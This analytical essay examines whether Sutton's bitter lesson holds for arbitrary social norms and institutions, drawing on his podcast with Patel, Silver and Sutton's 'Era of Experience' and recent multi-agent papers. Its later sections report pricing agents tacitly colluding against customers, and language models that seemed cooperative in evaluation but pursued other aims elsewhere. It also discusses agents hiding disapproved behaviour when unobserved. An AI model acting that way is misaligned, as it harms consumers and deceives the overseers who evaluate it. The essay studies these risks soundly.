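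Sutton didn't mention norms or institutions, and by "arbitrary" he probably meant irregular and detailed, rather than replaceable with no loss of function. But a norm is a fact about how agents treat one another, so his advice seems to cover it. The word "outside" also matters, because a learning method can capture something outside the agent only if the agent can observe it.

Research on cooperation offers some evidence both for and against building in ideas about multiple agents. LOLA gave agents a formula for how a partner learns. Weis and colleagues later got ordinary learning agents to cooperate without any such formula, just by varying their training partners. This resembles the pattern Sutton described, although the later method depended more on a better choice of partners than on extra computation. Other-play, however, benefited from built-in knowledge. It specified which features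 of Hanabi were interchangeable, a kind of symmetry Sutton wanted researchers to leave out, and separately trained agents then scored far better together. More self-play wouldn't necessarily have helped, because agents that train only with familiar partners have no reason to avoid private conventions.

### Rules written by hand

If Sutton was warning only against knowledge that researchers write into a program, then training a language model to learn manners from text is consistent with his advice.

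Sutton's example of speech recognition fits this reading well. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition in which some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical methods that needed much more computation, and they won. Deep learning later improved on those methods with even less built-in knowledge and "huge training sets" of recorded speech. The sound of the word "bread" is as arbitrary as the side of the road people drive on, and nobody expected a speech recogniser to discover it through self-play. Sutton still counted these systems as successes for learning.

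Manners seem to work the same way. A programmer who wrote "join the end of the line" would never finish adding exceptions for people like a man whose wife is holding his place, a customer who only wants to return a tray, or the old man from across the road. Language models have learned many such rules from text, at least for the United States.

On this reading, the bitter lesson applies to inherited rules too. The thesis requires a society's arbitrary rules to come from the people who have them, but it doesn't require a programmer to type them in. A developer can also tell a model about a new rule after training. In the simulated café, telling GPT-5.6 Sol the hidden rule roughly doubled its success rate.

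### Doing without human data

A stricter reading is that machines shouldn't learn from human records at all. Ineffable Intelligence appears to take this view, judging by Huang and Lin's description of its method.

Arbitrary norms are a clear counterexample to the bitter lesson if machines learn from scratch in a closed simulation. More computation can shorten the search for a rule with a hidden function, such as how to prepare bitter manioc. But when a convention has two equally good options, more computation doesn't improve agents' chance of matching a society's choice beyond that of a coin flip.

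The counterexample may not matter much in practice if a learner needs only a little human data. In the traffic game, twenty observations were enough, and the learner got the rest from self-play. A developer could follow Sutton's approach almost entirely and add the missing information at the end. This would be much harder for a language or a legal system, where far more information is missing and a learner also has to work out what each example means.

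In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the bitter lesson would still apply once machines could do AI research themselves. Sutton replied that it was an empirical observation about seventy years of history and didn't have to apply to the next seventy. Manners also differ from the fields in Sutton's essay because they vary by place. A greeting that is polite in one country may be rude in another, while a winning position in Go is winning everywhere.

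### Sutton on language models

In the same interview, Sutton was unsure whether to count large language models as a success for the bitter lesson, because they use massive computation but also take in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of an approach that relies on human knowledge and eventually loses. This view is closer to the stricter reading than his treatment of speech recognition was.

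Sutton's main complaint was that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He also argued that it has no goal in the outside world, so nothing makes one answer better than another. Patel replied that imitating people gives a model a reasonable starting point for learning by trial and error. Language models trained further in this way had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that researchers could always have started with human knowledge, but doing so had always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that they become locked into the approach.

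In physics, the distinction between what people say and what happens is clear. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of falling bridges may still be unable to predict whether a particular bridge will fall. The distinction is less clear in a queue, where much of what happens after someone cuts in consists of what other people say. A model that can predict their remarks has learned a good part of the social world, though it may be unable to predict silent reactions, such as a glare.

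The danger of getting locked in also differs between Go and manners. Human games limited DeepMind's early Go program because people had overlooked strong moves. But a guest can't become more polite by discovering a greeting that the host has never seen. When the aim is to match what people do, knowledge of what they do can hold a learner back only if it is mistaken, out of date or from the wrong place. (Such errors are common, as Eriksson and colleagues found.)

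Sutton had a stronger case in complaining that language models don't change when something unexpected happens. In the café, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol stuck to its guess.

### The dog in the footnote

A third reading of Sutton is that he favours experience over records, and that an agent's experience includes people. Silver and Sutton say so explicitly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Most of the essay describes a shift from "the era of human data" to one in which agents learn mainly by acting and observing the results, but a footnote adds that experience and human data are not exact opposites. It gives the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience, but "human interaction is part of its experience".

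A dog can learn to stay off the sofa without reading about it or seeing it demonstrated. The rule is specific to its household, and the dog next door may have learned a different one. Under the thesis, this counts as inheritance, because each dog got its rule from the people who had it. If this is what Sutton means by learning from experience, the bitter lesson and the thesis don't conflict.

The example also shows how Silver and Sutton's essay differs from a proposal to learn everything in a closed simulation. They describe an earlier "era of simulation", in which agents mastered board games and video games but did not progress to reality, where problems are open-ended and rewards seem poorly defined. They want future agents to act in the real world over many years. Ineffable Intelligence, by contrast, appears to be planning simulated worlds. If no people ever enter them, the agent will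 lack the contact with people that the dog has. The company could still move its agents into the real world afterwards, or connect people to the simulation.

Sutton made the argument in more everyday terms when Patel asked how new employees become useful. He said the world is so large that nobody can teach an agent everything in advance, so it has to learn what its particular colleagues like, "as opposed to what average people like". He meant this as a criticism of language models, but it applies equally to an agent that has met only other simulated agents.

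### When the judgment is the consequence

Silver and Sutton distinguish two ways people can reward an agent. An expert might rate a cake recipe just from reading it, or someone might eat the cake and report whether it was tasty. They prefer the second kind, which they call grounded, because it measures the effect of the agent's action. An agent trained on the expert's ratings can't learn that an odd-looking recipe tastes wonderful if the expert always marks it down.

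With manners, the distinction between people's judgments and the consequences of an action partly breaks down. The taste of a cake depends on its ingredients as well as on the person eating it, so an expert who has only read the recipe can be wrong about it. But whether it is rude to keep a hat on indoors depends entirely on how people regard it, so their disapproval is both a judgment and the consequence that matters. If the owners of a house consider hats rude indoors, an agent therefore can't discover that they are mistaken about their own house.

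An expert can still be wrong about a particular place. An etiquette writer in London might approve of something that offends everyone at a village bakery, and a robot there would learn more from the customers' faces than from the writer. For local rules like these, grounded feedback has the advantage of coming from the people who hold them.

Silver and Sutton's argument for learning from experience works better for beliefs about nature than for social conventions. They suggest that an agent trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, while one trained on ideas from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. To move beyond each way of thinking, people had to run experiments and compare the results with their predictions. An experiment could also correct the belief that eggs harm pregnant women, but it couldn't show that a country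 drives on the wrong side of the road.

### Is imitation a small thing?

Patel raised Joseph Henrich's account of culture with Sutton, using the example of seal hunting in the Arctic. No individual could work out alone how to find a seal, kill it and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton said he thought about it the same way, but called such copying "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction. He also said that imitation is not a basic animal learning process, and that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

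The LessWrong reply *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* objects that Sutton's denial that people learn by imitation makes sense only within his theory of learning. It adds that the two men were talking past each other, since Patel was thinking of science and engineering while Sutton was thinking of human infants, which became clear rather late in the conversation.

Zebra finches help to resolve the disagreement. A young male copies the syllables of an adult's song, which looks like imitation, but no adult shows him which muscles to move. He has to find that out by practising, much as Sutton said infants do when they try to make the sounds they hear. Sutton can therefore be right that the bird gets no examples of the correct action, but the thesis requires only that the bird got its song from its tutor, which is still true.

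"Small" is also ambiguous. Copying may account for a small part of what a child learns in its first year, which is mostly how to see, reach and crawl, but it accounts for nearly all the difference in manners between a child in Osaka and one in Lagos. A complete understanding of squirrels would not include any knowledge of human institutions such as the law of trusts.

### Inventing instead of matching

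The strongest answer to the thesis is that the goal is to discover new institutions rather than reproduce existing ones. Silver told WIRED in April 2026 that a superintelligence should discover "new forms of science or technology or government or economics". A machine would not need to rediscover British elections before inventing a better kind. Silver and Sutton point out that AlphaZero changed how people play chess and Go, which it could not have done if it had only matched their play.

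This answer makes the thesis less important without refuting it as a claim about what agents can recover. Someone who wants a better way to run a bakery might be satisfied with numbered tickets and may not care whether the machine would also have come up with a line on the left.

Unlike a chess move, however, an institution needs other people's cooperation. A brilliant new move works the first time somebody plays it, but a new traffic rule works only once drivers expect one another to follow it. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right early one morning in September 1967, after a long public campaign to make sure that everyone changed together. Voters had rejected the switch by a large majority in 1955. If a machine invents an institution, people will still have to inherit knowledge, but they will inherit it from the machine. The machine would also have to know the existing rules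 to plan a safe transition from them.

The other difficulty is how to score the result. According to Kahn, Ineffable Intelligence wants to build superintelligence with the same methods that DeepMind used for its game-playing programs. The rules of those games defined what counted as winning. Suppose that in a simulation, one tax system produces an average income of $50,000 and gives the poorest tenth of households $10,000, while another produces an average of $45,000 and gives the poorest tenth $20,000. More computation could make these figures more precise, but it wouldn't show which system is better.

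Silver and Sutton suggest letting users choose how to combine measurable signals. Someone who wants to get fitter, for example, might have an agent try to improve a combination of heart rate, sleep and daily steps. This is reasonable for one person's fitness, but a country would first have to agree on the combination, and it would need an existing institution, such as a parliament, to do so.

### Institutions for agents that can be copied

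New institutions may be easier to introduce among machines than among people, and machines might also need them more. Gurney and Morstatter (2026) argue in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that researchers have taken nearly all their ideas about auctions, markets and contracts from one case, human societies. People have private minds, can't copy a skill without teaching it, and persist as single individuals. Software agents need not have any of these limits, so familiar institutions may be a small sample of what is possible.

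Their main example is an agent that plans delivery routes well. Somebody makes an exact copy of its skill, and an institution has to determine what the copy is. Gurney and Morstatter built three possibilities:

- The copy is a new supplier, which owns its skill, does its own work and gets paid for it.
- The copy isn't a participant at all. The original owner licenses the skill to a temporary worker, which has no account and disappears after one task, and the owner collects the payment.
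- The copy is a successor of the original. It takes on the original's standing commitments but not its money, and the whole family shares the duty to perform each task. Whoever does the work gets paid and releases the others from the duty.

In Gurney and Morstatter's simulation, sixteen planners and sixteen copies served eight customers, who posted 64 tasks. The routes, completion times and results were identical under all three arrangements. But the first and third had 40 economic participants, while the second had 24, plus 64 temporary workers that never held an account. Gurney and Morstatter looked for a human institution that matched the whole third arrangement and didn't find one, although parts of it resemble the division of a company.

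This supports Silver's hope that there are economic forms nobody has tried. It also supports Step 3 of the thesis, that institutions have some features where several alternatives would have worked equally well. The 64 tasks didn't determine who owned a copy or who owed what to whom, and an observer who saw only the routes couldn't have told which arrangement applied.

The simulation provides little evidence about whether any of the arrangements is a good idea. Every task succeeded, so it didn't test what happens when a family of copies fails in its shared duty. People also designed all three arrangements, so the agents didn't discover them. Gurney and Morstatter accept that a careful search might keep leading back to familiar human forms, which would be evidence that those forms don't depend on limits peculiar to humans. They also cite a result by the economist Narayana Kocherlakota that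 a sufficiently complete memory of past dealings can replace money. A society of agents with such a memory might never invent money and be no worse off.

### Agents that cooperate against everyone else

Institutions that suit machines may not suit the people who live alongside them. Suppose two bakeries let learning programs set their prices. Each program learns that whenever it cuts the price of a loaf, the other soon does the same and both earn less, so they settle on a high price. The same reciprocity keeps two households from overfishing a shared pond, but here it benefits the bakeries while their customers pay more for bread.

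*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) reports that several research groups have found pricing algorithms and agents running on language models that learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Evidence that agents learn to cooperate with one another is therefore not evidence that they will cooperate with people.

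Trivedi and colleagues call an approach to building AI "solipsistic" if it treats the rest of the world as a fixed source of feedback. In standard reinforcement learning, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in situation s leads to situation s′ doesn't depend on what the agent has learned to do. But people notice how a machine behaves and change their own behaviour in response, so the relevant probability becomes P_π(s′ | s, a), where π is the machine's policy. Training data collected before anyone had met the machine can't contain this probability.

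In one of their examples, programs book restaurant tables, and a booking initially guarantees a table. One program learns to make three bookings for each customer and cancel two at the last minute, which gives its customers more choice. Once every program does this, two thirds of the bookings at a restaurant with 20 tables are cancelled, so the restaurant starts accepting 60. On a night when more than a third of the parties turn up, some are turned away. Each program did what its designers asked, but together they removed the guarantee that made booking useful.

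Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a sufficiently intelligent machine could predict how people will respond, because a new machine creates situations that have never occurred, people react to the predictions themselves, and there are too many participants to model. They add that a correct prediction wouldn't be enough. People accept a court's decision partly because they had a chance to argue their case, and they might resist the same decision if a machine imposed it without hearing them.

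A closed simulation with many agents avoids part of the problem, since its agents train with others that adapt. But they adapt to one another, not to people. One copy of the Diplomacy program DORA did very badly even when the other players were copies of a separately trained DORA.

### Objections to the argument

Some researchers think one well-aligned system would be easier to oversee than many interacting ones, which might collude or get into arms races. Trivedi and colleagues agree that groups of systems can fail in these ways, but they reply that even a single system has to operate among people, companies and other software, so training it alone doesn't let it avoid interaction.

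Competition might also eliminate machines that treat people badly, because customers would abandon them. Trivedi and colleagues argue that this works only when the same parties meet repeatedly, can recognise one another and can damage a cheat's reputation. AI systems often act anonymously or through intermediaries. The experiments in which agents learned reciprocity are consistent with these conditions, since nearly all of them used repeated games or gave every agent a visible record.

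One reply to the objection that no disaster has happened yet is that correcting a technology becomes expensive once everybody depends on it. This is a reason for caution, but not evidence that a disaster is likely.

A further problem is that they define cooperation as the process by which a society chooses among its possible equilibria. A machine that trained alone has taken no part in that process, so the conclusion follows partly from the definition. The evidence on cooperation in the ordinary sense is more mixed. Agents trained by fictitious co-play, without human data, worked well with people in Overcooked, although both players in that game share a goal. Part of the criticism also wouldn't apply to an agent that keeps learning after its release, as Silver and Sutton propose, because it wouldn't treat the world as fixed.

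### Normative competence

Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the studies of silly rules, and the political scientist Barry Weingast have a theory that explains why separate groups of agents might conflict. In their model, a social order is an equilibrium in which self-interested agents punish whatever a shared authority classifies as wrong. The authority may be a court, a council or just common opinion. The order is stable only if everyone uses the same classification. The agents need not be human, so a population of machines could have a stable order while classifying acts quite differently from the people around it.

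Hadfield and colleagues therefore want machines to have what they call normative competence, the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour provoked them, and act differently afterwards. They doubt that developers can protect a democracy by collecting its values and storing them in a model, because a democracy keeps changing its rules. For example, a new law might require drivers to wear seat belts for the first time.

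This proposal fits Sutton's advice surprisingly well, because it builds in a way of finding rules rather than the rules themselves. Current models are only partly competent in this sense. The best completed the café tasks without a violation about half the time.

Silver and Sutton similarly hope that an agent that learns from experience could recognise when its behaviour was causing concern or distress and change it. If a machine were told to make paperclips, they suggest, people could correct its goal in the same way before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

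An agent can avoid disapproval either by stopping the behavior or by hiding it. Trivedi and colleagues point to experiments in which language models appeared cooperative during evaluation but pursued other aims elsewhere. An agent that learned norms only from sanctions would have no reason to keep them when nobody was watching.

It also matters whose reactions the agent learns from. Silver and Sutton propose using feedback from the agent's user. A customer who sends a robot to buy bread may be delighted that it comes back early, even if it pushed past nine people in the queue, who have no way to rate it. A robot that learned from the whole queue's reactions would behave better, but its owner might prefer the one that pushes past people.

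Sutton seems less troubled by the prospect that machines will live by rules unlike ours. When Patel proposed giving AI systems good values, as parents try to do with their children, Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. He expects children to keep developing values that seem strange to their parents, and thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop as one would like. But he also said that change should be voluntary. That would be difficult if the new rules came out of a closed simulation, because people can't meaningfully agree to a rule they don't understand. He and Silver concede that moving away from human data may make AI systems harder to interpret.
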